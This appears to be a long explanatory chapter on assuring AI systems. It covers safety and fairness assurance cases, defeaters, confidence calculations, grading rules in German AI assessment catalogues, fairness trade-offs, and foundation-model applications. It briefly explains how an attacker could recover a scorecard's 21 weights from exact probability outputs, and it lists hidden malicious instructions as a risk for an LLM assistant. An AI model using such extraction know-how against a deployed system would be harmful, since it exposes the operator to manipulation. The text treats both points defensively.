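Later work has tried to make assurance cases easier to write and compare. Lee and colleagues point out that two teams may mean quite different things by a "robustness claim". They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types. The carmaker's comparison with attentive human drivers, for example, would be a comparative argument. Lee and colleagues also provide reusable templates and patterns. They apply the approach to a system that evaluates tenders for a government, although much of their work is aimed at generative models, whose abilities developers often discover only after training.

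UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, covers autonomous products such as self-driving cars. Its third edition appeared in March 2023. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, have it assessed independently, and check its claims against data from the road after launch. The standard lists many topics that the case has to address, but it sets no maximum miss rate and prescribes no particular technology. Because it covers the whole product, a carmaker can use it to look for hazards outside the scope of AMLAS.

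ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The carmaker has to derive safety requirements for the AI system, show that the data and the model meet them, monitor the system in use, and combine the evidence in an assurance argument. The document is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is more provisional than a full ISO standard.

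### Fairness and ethical principles

The same form works for properties other than safety. The bank's main claim might be that its credit-scoring system does not put reliable applicants at an unjustified disadvantage. It could support this with three sub-claims:

- Equalised odds is a suitable definition of fairness for these loans. The evidence is the bank's comparison with other definitions and the views of its applicants.
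- The gaps between groups are at most five percentage points. The evidence is the test on 10,000 applications.
- The repayment records are good enough for this test. The evidence is a manual check of a sample, and the bank assumes that credit bureau records represent the applicants it refused.

If an assessor rejects the first sub-claim, the measured gaps no longer support the main claim, however small they are.

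*Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Hauer, Adler and Zweig, 2021) proposes combining an assurance case with acceptance tests that developers and other stakeholders agree on before development. Under this approach, the bank would have to set its five-point limit before seeing any results, and the assurance case would explain why that limit is strict enough.

Porter and colleagues propose an argument pattern based on ethical principles, which Lee and colleagues cite as an example of assurance beyond technical safety. The pattern's main claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable in its context. To support this claim, the writer has to argue that the system brings benefits, avoids unacceptable harm, respects people's autonomy, and distributes its benefits and risks fairly.

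The safety argument for the pedestrian detector leaves out who bears the risk. The people in the car get most of the benefit, while pedestrians, who never agreed to take part, bear much of the risk. The detector could meet an overall limit of 1 in 10,000 even if most of the pedestrians it missed lived in a few badly lit districts. The carmaker would have to compare miss rates between districts and, if they differed widely, improve the detector in the dark or keep the car out of the badly lit districts at night.

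## Testing whether the argument holds

An assurance case can have a test report under every claim and its conclusion can still be wrong. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For the pedestrian detector, a reviewer might doubt the claim because customers have reported three near misses, or doubt the evidence because the test team lost a tenth of its recordings. The reviewer might also accept the evidence but doubt that it supports the claim, because the test drivers never passed a school at closing time.

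A good way to find such doubts is to assume that the evidence is correct and then try to describe a situation in which the claim is still false. The author can answer with evidence that this situation doesn't occur, or change the system or the claim so that the situation no longer matters. If neither is possible, the author should record the doubt as part of the residual risk.

| Fault | Example | What would answer it |
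|---|---|---|
| Evidence that does not bear on the claim | The bank claims that loan officers correct wrong refusals, and cites their training certificates | A sample of the officers' decisions, checked by an expert |
| A missing hazard | The carmaker's labellers did not count wheelchair users as pedestrians, so the tests ignore them | New labels and a separate test |
| Circular support | The bank trusts its default records because the model predicts them well, and trusts the model because it matches the records | A check of the records against the original payments |
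| An untested assumption | The carmaker assumes braking at 6 m/s² on a wet road, but has never tried it with worn tyres | Brake tests; at 5 m/s² the car needs 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 23 |
| An average that hides a subgroup | The model predicts that 7% of a set of borrowers will default, and 7% do, but the rate is 4% among employees and 16% among the self-employed | Separate results for each group |

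Circular support is easy to miss when its two halves are in different chapters, so it helps to draw the links as arrows. A hidden subgroup may not appear anywhere in the file, in which case the reviewer needs the underlying data to find it.

### Faults in three real safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) looks for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. They cover letting aircraft fly closer together vertically, managing European airspace as a whole, and storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay. Two of the researchers reviewed each case separately, then agreed on which comments pointed to real fallacies.

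| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 (one later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the first case, the claim was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four supporting statements were only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The argument in the airspace case was that the whole was safe because each region was safe, but it did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The waste case was the most convincing, but it gave no support for the claim that its treatment of uncertainty was conservative.

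Greenwell and colleagues sorted 33 common fallacies into eight categories, for reviewers without training in logic. One of these fallacies is arguing from ignorance. A carmaker that says no evidence of further hazards exists commits it if nobody looked for such evidence, but the argument is legitimate if a thorough search found none.

The study shows that faulty reasoning occurs in real safety cases, but not that the systems were unsafe. The sample is small, and the two air traffic cases were preliminary. The reviewers' agreement was low partly because reviewer A stopped marking one fault that kept recurring.

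Two separate reviews also give a rough estimate of how many faults remain. In the airspace case, reviewer B found eight faults, including four of the ten that reviewer A found, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all the faults, there are about 20 in total, six more than the two reviewers found between them. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for anyone to see.

### Writing to prove that a system is safe

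*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers it a basic weakness of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, so its author knows the conclusion before starting. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) added that most published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers share this bias with authors.

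The best-known example is the loss of a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Fuel leaked onto hot pipes and started a fire that the crew could not reach (Haddon-Cave, *Zen and Safety Cases*, 2017). All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft type, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

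The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were evidence to the contrary, but Haddon-Cave told the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference that they had not raised the alarm.

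However, Haddon-Cave wrote that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the loss (reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The accident is strong evidence that a safety case can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether another method would have worked better.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

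One reply to Leveson is that confirmation bias affects every kind of regulation, as a contributor to the *NYTimes* discussion argued. An engineer who follows a fixed list of tests can also assume the product is safe and ignore an odd result. This is true, but it does not make the bias in safety cases less harmful.

A better reply is to make authors look for defeaters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters into types, which an author can use as a checklist.

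Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make this search part of their method, *Assurance 2.0*. Those writing an assurance case record each potential defeater and how they resolved it, so that later reviewers need not repeat the work. They can also write a *countercase*, an assurance case for the opposite of the main claim. For the detector, they would argue as strongly as possible that it reports more than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians too late, perhaps pointing to winter coats, new kinds of scooter or streets that the test drivers avoided.

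Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well a piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. Suppose a detector makes no late reports in 100 encounters. The chance of this result is 99% if the true rate of late reports is 1 in 10,000 and 90% if the rate is ten times as high, so the result hardly supports the claim that the rate is 1 in 10,000.

Some doubts will remain, because nobody can test every street. Under Assurance 2.0, the author records them and argues that the risk they leave is acceptable. An assessor should be suspicious of a long case that lists no remaining doubts.

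Independent review is the other common remedy, but it did not prevent the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case, which had an independent adviser. A reviewer needs enough time and data to examine a case, and the authority to reject it. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, covers those shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

Such reviews also need enough qualified people. Leveson reported in 2014 that Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore oil installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. An American inspector would have had to review the cases for nearly 60 installations.

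### Do assurance cases improve safety?

There is little evidence either way. Leveson found few objective studies comparing safety cases with other forms of regulation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the risk of confirmation bias seriously, but they point out that one can ask whether any safety activity works and is worth its cost, and that the question is unanswered for most of them.

Accident statistics don't settle whether safety cases improve safety. Supporters can point to Britain's good record on safety at work, but Leveson replies that this record is at least a century older than safety cases. She points to civil aviation, which has very few accidents and relies on prescribed procedures. That comparison is also weak, because aviation differs from other industries in many ways besides its regulation.

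In the same discussion, Andrew Rae of the University of York agreed that nobody should make sweeping claims without evidence. He expected properly written safety cases to be at least as good as fixed rules, because somebody still has to judge whether the rules suit the product. But he doubted that any industry, except perhaps the railways, consistently used safety cases properly. He suggested smaller experiments, for example on which errors reviewers notice and whether they miss more when told that a system is probably safe.

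An assessor should therefore give a carmaker credit for sound evidence and reasoning in its assurance case, not for simply having one.

### Putting a number on confidence

Engineers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. One method, *subjective logic*, splits an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are

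*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Suppose the carmaker claims that its car copes with a blinded camera. This requires a monitor to notice the problem and the car to slow down. On a test track, the monitor works in all 18 trials, and the car slows down in 16 of 18:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor works on the track | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
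| The car slows down | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The engineers also have to judge whether a monitor that works on the track will also work on the road. They might assign this a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. If they reject any monitor that fails on the track, their belief that the monitor works on the road is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, with an uncertainty of 0.145.

Both parts must work. If the two opinions rest on separate evidence and the engineers start with even odds for each part, the combined opinion is

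*b* = *b*₁*b*₂ + (*b*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*b*₂)/3 ≈ 0.75
*d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ − *d*₁*d*₂ = 0.10
*u* = 1 − *b* − *d* ≈ 0.15.

A single probability, here about 79%, would hide the difference between disbelief and uncertainty. The uncertainty is a reason to run more trials, while the disbelief comes from two failures that the engineers should investigate.

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give rules of this kind for a whole GSN diagram, including its assumptions. They tested the rules on a small invented argument with three pieces of evidence. When they entered complete belief in all three, belief in the main claim was 0.86, because each step added some uncertainty. With more realistic values, the result was 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

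The example shows that the rules produce a result, but not that anyone should trust it. One claim in the diagram had no evidence at all, yet belief in the main claim still reached 0.86. The rules treated that claim as optional extra support, so its lack of evidence did not lower the score. A reader who sees only the final score would not notice that the evidence was missing.

### Counterexamples

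Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested twelve earlier methods by changing the examples their inventors had published. Nine methods gave implausible results. The other three had no example suitable for a fair test.

One of their arguments covers 21 hazards. The method under test gave these scores for the claim that the developers had dealt with all of them:

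| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Strong evidence against the claim for one hazard | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| The same evidence, with 19 other hazards counted as one | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

In the second version, good evidence about other hazards hides a serious problem. In the third, the score falls sharply even though the system has not changed. With another method, reducing confidence in the completeness of a system's hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%.

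Graydon and Holloway argue that showing these cases are rare, and that the methods usually work, would take studies of typical analysts and typical arguments. They found almost none. In one experiment with 31 students, a method's results differed from the students' ratings by about one step on a five-point scale, but the researchers had used the same ratings to tune the method.

The rules of Herd and colleagues partly answer the first counterexample. If every hazard has to be under control, a disbelief of 0.90 about one of them makes the total at least 0.90, however good the other evidence is. The problem of counting hazards remains. Suppose a team splits one hazard with a disbelief of 0.10 into ten, using the same evidence for each. The combined disbelief rises to

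1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The rule assumes separate evidence for each claim, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments often violate this. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid part of the problem by calculating probabilities only for arguments that are already logically sound. Strong evidence that one hazard is out of control would stop the case before anyone calculated a score.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should use such scores to decide whether to put a critical system into service until better evidence supports them. An assessor can still use the calculation to find weak points in the argument, for example by changing one opinion at a time and seeing how the result changes.

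### Updating confidence on the road

Confidence can also change once a system is in use. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tested this with a traffic cone detector in a driving simulator. In earlier tests, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These results gave a belief of 0.956 and a disbelief of 0.043 before they added uncertainty about data quality.

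This is an opinion about whether the detector will find the next cone. It would be the same whether the safety case required the detector to find 90% of cones or 99%, even though the data support the 90% requirement and contradict the 99% one.

During the simulated drive, a monitor checked ten images at a time and recorded a violation for each image in which the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. Belief in the detector fell after violations and recovered slowly. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night-time drive left more uncertainty because it produced little data.

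The method therefore reacts as its designers intended, but they did not test whether the resulting confidence was correct. The monitor's limit is also lenient. A detector that misses four out of ten cones in every image never causes a violation, so confidence in it would keep rising. The simulator provides the position of every cone, but a real car would need another way to detect missed cones.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, link confidence to the car's surroundings. They test this on an automated parking function that must not hit pedestrians. They use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how they affect each other, to combine conditions such as rain, lighting and speed with the object detector's uncertainty. To estimate that uncertainty, they run the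 detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and measure how much its outputs vary.

The network then calculates confidence in three parts of the safety argument: the data, the robustness of the model and the testing. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance showed in a simulator that the network could produce scores during a drive, but did not compare the scores with actual errors. Experts supplied many of the initial probabilities. A carmaker could check such scores by grouping drives by confidence and counting the late reports in each group. The score is useless as a warning if drives with high confidence have as many late reports as drives with low confidence.

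### Automated review and drafting

Reviewing an assurance case by hand is slow and requires expensive experts. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposed software to do part of this work. A language model can also read the ordinary text in a case and suggest possible faults. The carmaker could ask the model to write a countercase, or to list hazards before it sees the carmaker's own list.

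Using a model to draft the argument is riskier, because asking it to argue that the carmaker's detector is safe encourages a one-sided case, and fluent writing can make a weak step harder to notice. The engineers should check that every cited test exists and supports its claim. Having the same model review the draft is a poor safeguard, because it may miss the same faults it missed while drafting.

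The carmaker can measure how well a model reviews assurance cases by planting known faults in one. Suppose it plants 20 faults, and the model reports 60 problems, including 16 (80%) of the planted faults. If experts decide that 11 of the other 44 reports are also correct, then 27 of the 60, or 45%, are correct. Human reviewers can take the same test, and Greenwell and colleagues planned a similar trial with students and engineers. But the carmaker can plant only faults it has already thought of, so a high score is weak evidence that a reviewer will find an unknown hazard.

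## Combining the findings into a verdict

By now the assessor has dozens of separate results and has to turn them into one judgement. Suppose the assessment of the credit-scoring system produced these findings:

| Subject | Finding | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | An outside expert can follow every step | The same |
| Accuracy | 83.4% of decisions are correct | At least 80% |
| Approval of people who would not repay | 20% in both groups | A gap of at most 5 points |
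| Approval of people who would repay | 90% in group A, 78% in group B | A gap of at most 5 points |

Chance does not explain the 12-point gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap, based on 10,000 test applications, runs from about 10 to 14 points. The system refuses 132 of every 600 reliable applicants in group B, whereas it would refuse 60 at group A's rate.

### The Fraunhofer rule

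The assessor first records the gap as a discrepancy in its risk area. The assessor then considers all the remaining risks in the dimension together, in view of the protection requirement, and grades them as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. For example, a four-point gap might be negligible by itself, but not if the same group also finds it harder to get a human review.

Poretschkin and colleagues then give a rule for the whole application. It covers every dimension with a medium or high protection requirement.

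| Remaining risks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable in at least one dimension | The assessor must not judge the application trustworthy |
| Negligible in every dimension | The assessor judges it trustworthy |
| None unacceptable but some non-negligible, and nobody can plausibly justify that conflicts between objectives make them unavoidable | The assessor should not judge it trustworthy |
| None unacceptable but some non-negligible, with a plausible case that all of them stem from "barely avoidable" conflicts and an explanation of the priorities chosen | The assessor may judge it trustworthy, and must explain why in detail |

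The fairness dimension has a high protection requirement, and the gap is more than twice the limit. An assessor would probably call the risk unacceptable, and the system would then fail the assessment despite the bank's good results on other dimensions. If the bank persuaded the assessor that the risk was non-negligible but acceptable, it would still have to show that a conflict with another dimension caused the gap.

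The grades have no numerical boundaries, so two assessors could disagree about how to grade a gap of seven points. The bank can make this less likely by proposing boundaries before the test. It might call a gap of up to five points negligible and a gap above eight points unacceptable.

The rule can also reject a usable system. Suppose the bank closes the gap between groups A and B, but the test includes too few applicants under 25 to show whether they are treated equally. If this risk is non-negligible, a strict reading of the rule rejects the system, because the risk comes from a shortage of data and not from a conflict between dimensions. The bank could have loan officers review every refusal of an applicant under 25, about ten a month, and the assessor might then grade the risk as negligible.

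### Averages and anchors in VDE SPEC 90012

VDE SPEC turns the levels A to G into scores from 0 to 6. The assessor averages the indicator scores within each criterion, rounds the result and converts it back into a letter. The criteria then count equally towards the grade for the value. Four rules modify this calculation:

- A *negative anchor* is a necessary condition. If it receives a G, the whole criterion receives a G.
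- A *positive anchor* is a sufficient condition. If it receives an A, the whole criterion receives an A.
- The assessor leaves out a *skippable* indicator that does not apply, and divides by the smaller number of indicators.
- If a product has several parts, such as two data sets, the worst one determines the grade for the indicator.

For example, indicator P2.1, on the anonymity of the data, is a positive anchor. If the maker justifies the claim that a data set contains no personal data, the criterion for protecting personal data receives an A. This is sensible because an attacker would have no personal data to extract.

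Skipping an indicator can move a grade in either direction. Suppose a company treats its external data labellers well (A) but does not monitor its supply chain (G). The two grades average 3, so the criterion for working conditions receives a D. A company that also does not monitor its supply chain but has no external labellers skips the first indicator and receives a G.

The calculation does not include the bank's fairness gap. The seven indicators for fairness during development assess how the maker worked, for instance whether it chose metrics together with the affected groups and published them. The bank could receive an A for all seven and still refuse reliable applicants far more often in group B. A competitor with no gap that chose its metrics without consulting anyone would receive at most a C for that indicator.

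Adding an indicator for the size of the gap would help less than expected. Suppose the bank has an A for everything else, including the other two fairness criteria (supply chain and ecological sustainability).

| How the gap counts | Fairness during development | Fairness overall |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, as in the specification | A | A |
| As an eighth indicator with a G | 6/8 = 0.75, which rounds to 1: B | 1/3, which rounds to 0: A |
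| As a negative anchor with a G | G | 6/3 = 2: C |

The second row shows how averaging hides a serious fault. Even a negative anchor leaves the bank with a C for fairness, because anchors work only within a criterion. (Hauschke and Hildebrandt write that the assessor rounds to "the next integer". If this always means rounding up, the A in the second row becomes a B.)

Averaging also assumes that the steps between levels are equal. The step from F to G may be the difference between some protection and none, while the step from A to B may concern only who can read a document. However, VDE SPEC doesn't combine the five values into one grade, so a good result for reliability cannot conceal a poor one for privacy.

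### A minimum for every criterion

The MISSION KI standard grades each observable from A to D, where D means the system does not meet the requirement. The combined grade for each criterion has to reach the level set by that criterion's protection requirement. The bank can apply the standard only as an exercise, because credit scoring is above the standard's risk threshold.

Suppose the assessor gives the bank a C for avoiding unjustified distortions because the bank analysed the gap but did little about it. A system with a high protection requirement needs an A here, so it fails regardless of its other grades.

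This result depends on where the minimum applies. The OECD entry describes the pass rule in one place as applying to each criterion and in another as applying to each value. Non-discrimination has three criteria, which are distortions, accessibility and stakeholder participation. If an assessor averaged them as in VDE SPEC, a B for distortions and an A for the others would give an A overall. The system would then pass on non-discrimination even though it failed on distortions. An assessor should therefore apply the minimum to each criterion and report those grades separately.

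Under a strict minimum, a system can also fail over a minor fault. Suppose the bank closes the gap and earns an A for every criterion except external communication, where it receives a B because its website describes last year's model. Transparency has a high protection requirement, so the system fails because of that B. The bank can correct the website in an afternoon, but some faults that do just as little harm take much longer to fix.

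Because the standard does not quantify the residual risk, a bank that passed would still not know how many reliable applicants it was refusing.

For this bank, the Fraunhofer rule is the best of the three because it stops a serious fault from being averaged away but lets the assessor weigh a small one. Its weakness is the exception for conflicts between dimensions, which a developer can easily misuse.

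### Fairness against accuracy

A conflict matters for the verdict only if no available design meets both targets. Suppose the bank trains more models and tests them on fresh data:

| Model | Correct decisions | Gap among reliable applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 83.4% | 12 points |
| Second | 83.4% | 7 points |
| Third | 83.0% | 4 points |
| Fourth | 82.0% | 1 point |

The second model shows that the bank could have narrowed the gap by five points without losing accuracy. The third makes four more errors per 1,000 applications than the current one, but it meets both the accuracy target of 80% and the fairness target of five points. The bank therefore cannot call its gap unavoidable. If its accuracy target were 83.2%, none of these models would meet both targets, and the assessor would have to ask why the bank needs the extra accuracy.

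Such alternatives are common. *Model multiplicity* means that many models can be equally accurate overall but make their errors on different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that developers who make some effort can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model with similar accuracy, but finding the *least* discriminatory one is difficult.

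The accuracy lost in making a model fairer also varies between types of model. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports eight evaluations of methods that adjust a model's decisions after training. In one of them, three models each closed 96–97% of the gap in favourable decisions. Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy, and logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, lost 14.8. A random forest, another combination of trees, lost only 1.0. In a different evaluation, however, a random forest lost 7.6 points and the gap widened. The adjustments also changed what the models were optimised for, so fairness does not account for the whole loss.

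Searching for a better model cannot remove every conflict. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) studied the *Pareto frontier*, the set of decision rules that cannot be made fairer without becoming less useful to the decision-maker, or more useful without becoming less fair. They proved that the frontier's position depends on the population, the value of each outcome to the decision-maker and the people affected, and the chosen measure of fairness, but not on the type of algorithm. To locate the frontier, the bank needs good estimates of how the probability of repayment is distributed in each group. If its system lies well below the frontier, a better rule exists, at least in theory, but if the system is already on the frontier, trying more algorithms with the same inputs will not help.

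Being on the frontier does not by itself justify a decision rule. Rules on the frontier can set a different cut-off for each group, which the bank's objective forbids, so the best rule open to the bank may lie below the frontier. Wilms and Heitz also give an example of a model that learned separate cut-offs without being given anyone's group membership. For some fairness metrics, the frontier includes rules that favour people who are less likely to succeed.

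Better data can remove a conflict between fairness and accuracy that no algorithm can. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) explains that a trade-off is inevitable in theory if the most accurate model makes different errors across groups and nobody can improve its accuracy for the worst-off group. In practice, researchers have improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in their existing data. For example, the bank might add records of rent payments, which could identify reliable borrowers in group B who have short credit histories.

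Sometimes the measured loss of accuracy is not real. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) discusses earlier work that called the trade-off a false notion when the test data are as biased as the training data. In the earlier example of unequal interest rates, 100 people in group B would default only because the bank charges them more, and the system refuses 80 of them. Approving those 80 would lower the measured accuracy by four points across 2,000 applicants. On equal terms they would all repay, and approving them would raise accuracy by four points. But the bank has to equalise the interest rates first, or the 80 will default.

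### Interpretability against performance

Poretschkin and colleagues use credit scoring to illustrate this conflict too. Experts may be unable to interpret a model that predicts repayment reliably, and after careful consideration it may be right to accept a less accurate model that they can interpret.

Suppose the bank compares its model with a scorecard that adds up points for 20 inputs and that a loan officer can check by hand. If the scorecard is right in 82.5% of cases and meets the fairness target, the bank can use it without missing any target. Similarly, to get the top grade under VDE SPEC, the maker has to choose the most intelligible model that can fulfil the purpose, even if another is more accurate, and publish the comparison.

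The conflict is real if no model that people can interpret meets every necessary target. For example, a carmaker may find that no readable set of rules detects pedestrians in camera images reliably enough. In the earlier ratings, the detector's reliability has a high protection requirement and its transparency a medium one, which is a good reason to put reliability first. The carmaker should still provide the transparency it can, such as recordings that let engineers investigate missed pedestrians.

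Many cases lie in between, and a change in design may settle them. If the scorecard were right only 79% of the time, the bank could use it for clear applications and refer borderline ones to loan officers. The bank could also replace several obscure inputs with one meaningful input, such as the share of income spent on debt payments. Adding software that explains a complex model's decisions afterwards is a weaker solution, because the explanation may not match how the model reached them. Under VDE SPEC, a model gets a higher grade if people can interpret it as a whole than if they can interpret only single decisions.

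### Transparency against security

Information that helps an applicant understand a decision can also help an attacker. Suppose the bank uses a scorecard that calculates the probability of default *p* from 20 inputs by the formula

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀.

An attacker who sees exact probabilities can recover all 21 weights by submitting 21 suitably chosen applications and solving the resulting equations. If the system shows only "approve" or "refuse", the attacker learns far less from each application. The Fraunhofer catalogue therefore requires the developer to show that the AI application outputs only what its users need.

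Much of this conflict disappears when the developer decides separately what each audience receives. In VDE SPEC, the top grade for access to the system itself allows the developer to limit access to operators, authorities and independent bodies such as watchdogs and researchers. The developer can also require a non-disclosure agreement, provided that it does not stop them from publishing their conclusions. The top grade for the general documentation and the names of the inputs does require public access.

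Separate access does not help when the person who deserves an explanation is also the possible attacker. A refused applicant who learns that an income of €1,800 would have been enough may invent a higher salary. The bank can largely remove this conflict by checking incomes against payslips, or by relying on inputs that people can improve only by becoming safer borrowers, such as how much debt they have. The conflict remains for inputs that are easy to fake and hard to check. The bank should ask whether it needs such inputs, because an applicant could learn about them from a friend even without an explanation from the bank.

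Human control can create a similar risk. If loan officers can overturn refusals, a dishonest officer can approve a friend's loan. A log and a second signature for large loans reduce this risk without removing the applicant's right to a review.

### Who may accept a remaining risk

Poretschkin and colleagues require an authority within the organisation to confirm the result of the weighing and assume responsibility for the residual risks. They also point to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's suggestion of an ethics review board to discuss such questions. A board can advise, but the bank should still name one person who can stop the system, because otherwise each board member can assume somebody else is responsible.

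The person who accepts the risk should not be the model's developer or a sales manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans. The assessor should not accept it either, because assessors judge whether the reasons for accepting the risk are good enough and would lose their independence if they shared responsibility for the decision.

An internal authority has a conflict of interest. Poretschkin and colleagues ask organisations to consider both the harm to the people affected and the harm to themselves, such as damage to their reputation. These harms can differ widely. The bank loses some interest income when it refuses 72 additional reliable borrowers, while one of those borrowers may lose the chance to replace a broken car and get to work. VDE SPEC partly addresses this by giving its best grades on trade-offs only to makers that involve the affected groups in weighing them.

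Applicants who are consulted may reasonably accept a slightly less accurate model, but neither they nor the bank's management can make unlawful discrimination acceptable. The Fraunhofer catalogue requires the bank to show that its distinction between justified and unjustified treatment complies with the law.

The acceptance should be specific enough for somebody to challenge it later. For the applicants under 25, it might read:

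> The test could not show whether the gap for applicants under 25 is within five points. The chief risk officer accepts this uncertainty until 30 June. Until then, loan officers will review every refusal in this age group. If they overturn more than a fifth of these refusals, the bank will stop automatic refusals for the group.

### When everything becomes a trade-off

Critics can object that the exception for conflicts could excuse almost anything, because nearly every improvement reduces accuracy, speed or secrecy, and a developer can therefore almost always name a conflict. The catalogue's wording allows this. It uses "unavoidable" for risks in one place and "barely avoidable" for conflicts in another, and the case for them only has to be plausible.

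The rule itself provides part of the answer. No conflict between dimensions can excuse an unacceptable risk, and cost alone is not such a conflict, so the bank cannot keep its gap merely because a new model would be expensive. But this protection depends on the grading, because a developer who gets an unacceptable risk regraded as acceptable can then use the exception. This is another reason to set the boundaries between grades before the test.

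The better reply is to require evidence that the bank searched for a fairer model. Under American law on unjustified differences in outcome, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes it, a lender could be liable if a refused applicant produced an equally accurate scoring model with a smaller gap in approval rates between men and women. Regulators have since weakened this rule for lending, but an assessor can still use the same test. The bank would have to list the models, inputs and cut-offs it tried, with the accuracy and the gap for each, and explain why it rejected every fairer one.

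A long list of models is not proof, because the bank may have tried 1,000 versions of the same poor idea. The assessor can ask for different types of model and new inputs, and compare the best result with the frontier. If 1,000 models all had a true gap of 12 points and their test errors were independent, the best would appear to have a gap of only about nine by luck alone. The bank should therefore retest its best model on fresh applications, as should any critic who claims to have found a fairer one.

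## Applications built on general-purpose models

Suppose the bank adds an assistant that answers customers' questions about its loans. The bank pays another company for access to a large language model instead of training its own, then writes instructions for the model and connects it to the bank's documents. Such a model is *general-purpose*, because people can use it for many tasks that its developer never specified. Researchers also call it a *foundation model*.

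The assistant fits poorly with two assumptions of the Fraunhofer catalogue. The catalogue assumes a single AI component, but the assistant might use one model to find the right document, another to write the answer and a third to check it. The catalogue also expects the developer to describe the application domain, which is difficult when customers can type anything. Both problems get worse if the assistant is an *agent*, meaning that the model chooses and carries out actions, such as moving a payment date.

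### What falls to the model and what to the application

Fraunhofer IAIS adapted its method in a white paper, *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024). The paper concludes that an assessor can establish trustworthiness only for a specific application, not for the model in general. A general-purpose model's tasks are open-ended, so no amount of evidence can show that it "can do everything". The acceptable balance between accuracy and data protection, for example, depends on the use, as does the risk. The same software for recognising people could switch on a porch light or help to run a driverless train.

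The two phases of the catalogue remain, with one new step, the choice of a model:

| Step | What it means for the bank's assistant |
|---|---|
| Define the task and the application domain | Accept written questions about consumer loans, and decline everything else |
| Analyse the risks and choose metrics | Add risks such as invented facts, a confident tone that discourages checking, and malicious instructions hidden in a message |
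| Choose a model | Compare models on benchmarks and read the suppliers' documentation |
| Choose the data | Collect little or no training data, but still collect test data |
| Develop and test | Test the model together with the bank's instructions, documents and filters |
| Monitor | Keep testing, because the model and the connected systems can change |

Defining the domain remains hard. In one of the white paper's examples, a model reads a text and determines which side of a coin is facing up. The domain is limited to texts with at most two flips, which anyone can check. The bank's limit is vaguer, because a customer may ask about a loan and a divorce in the same sentence.

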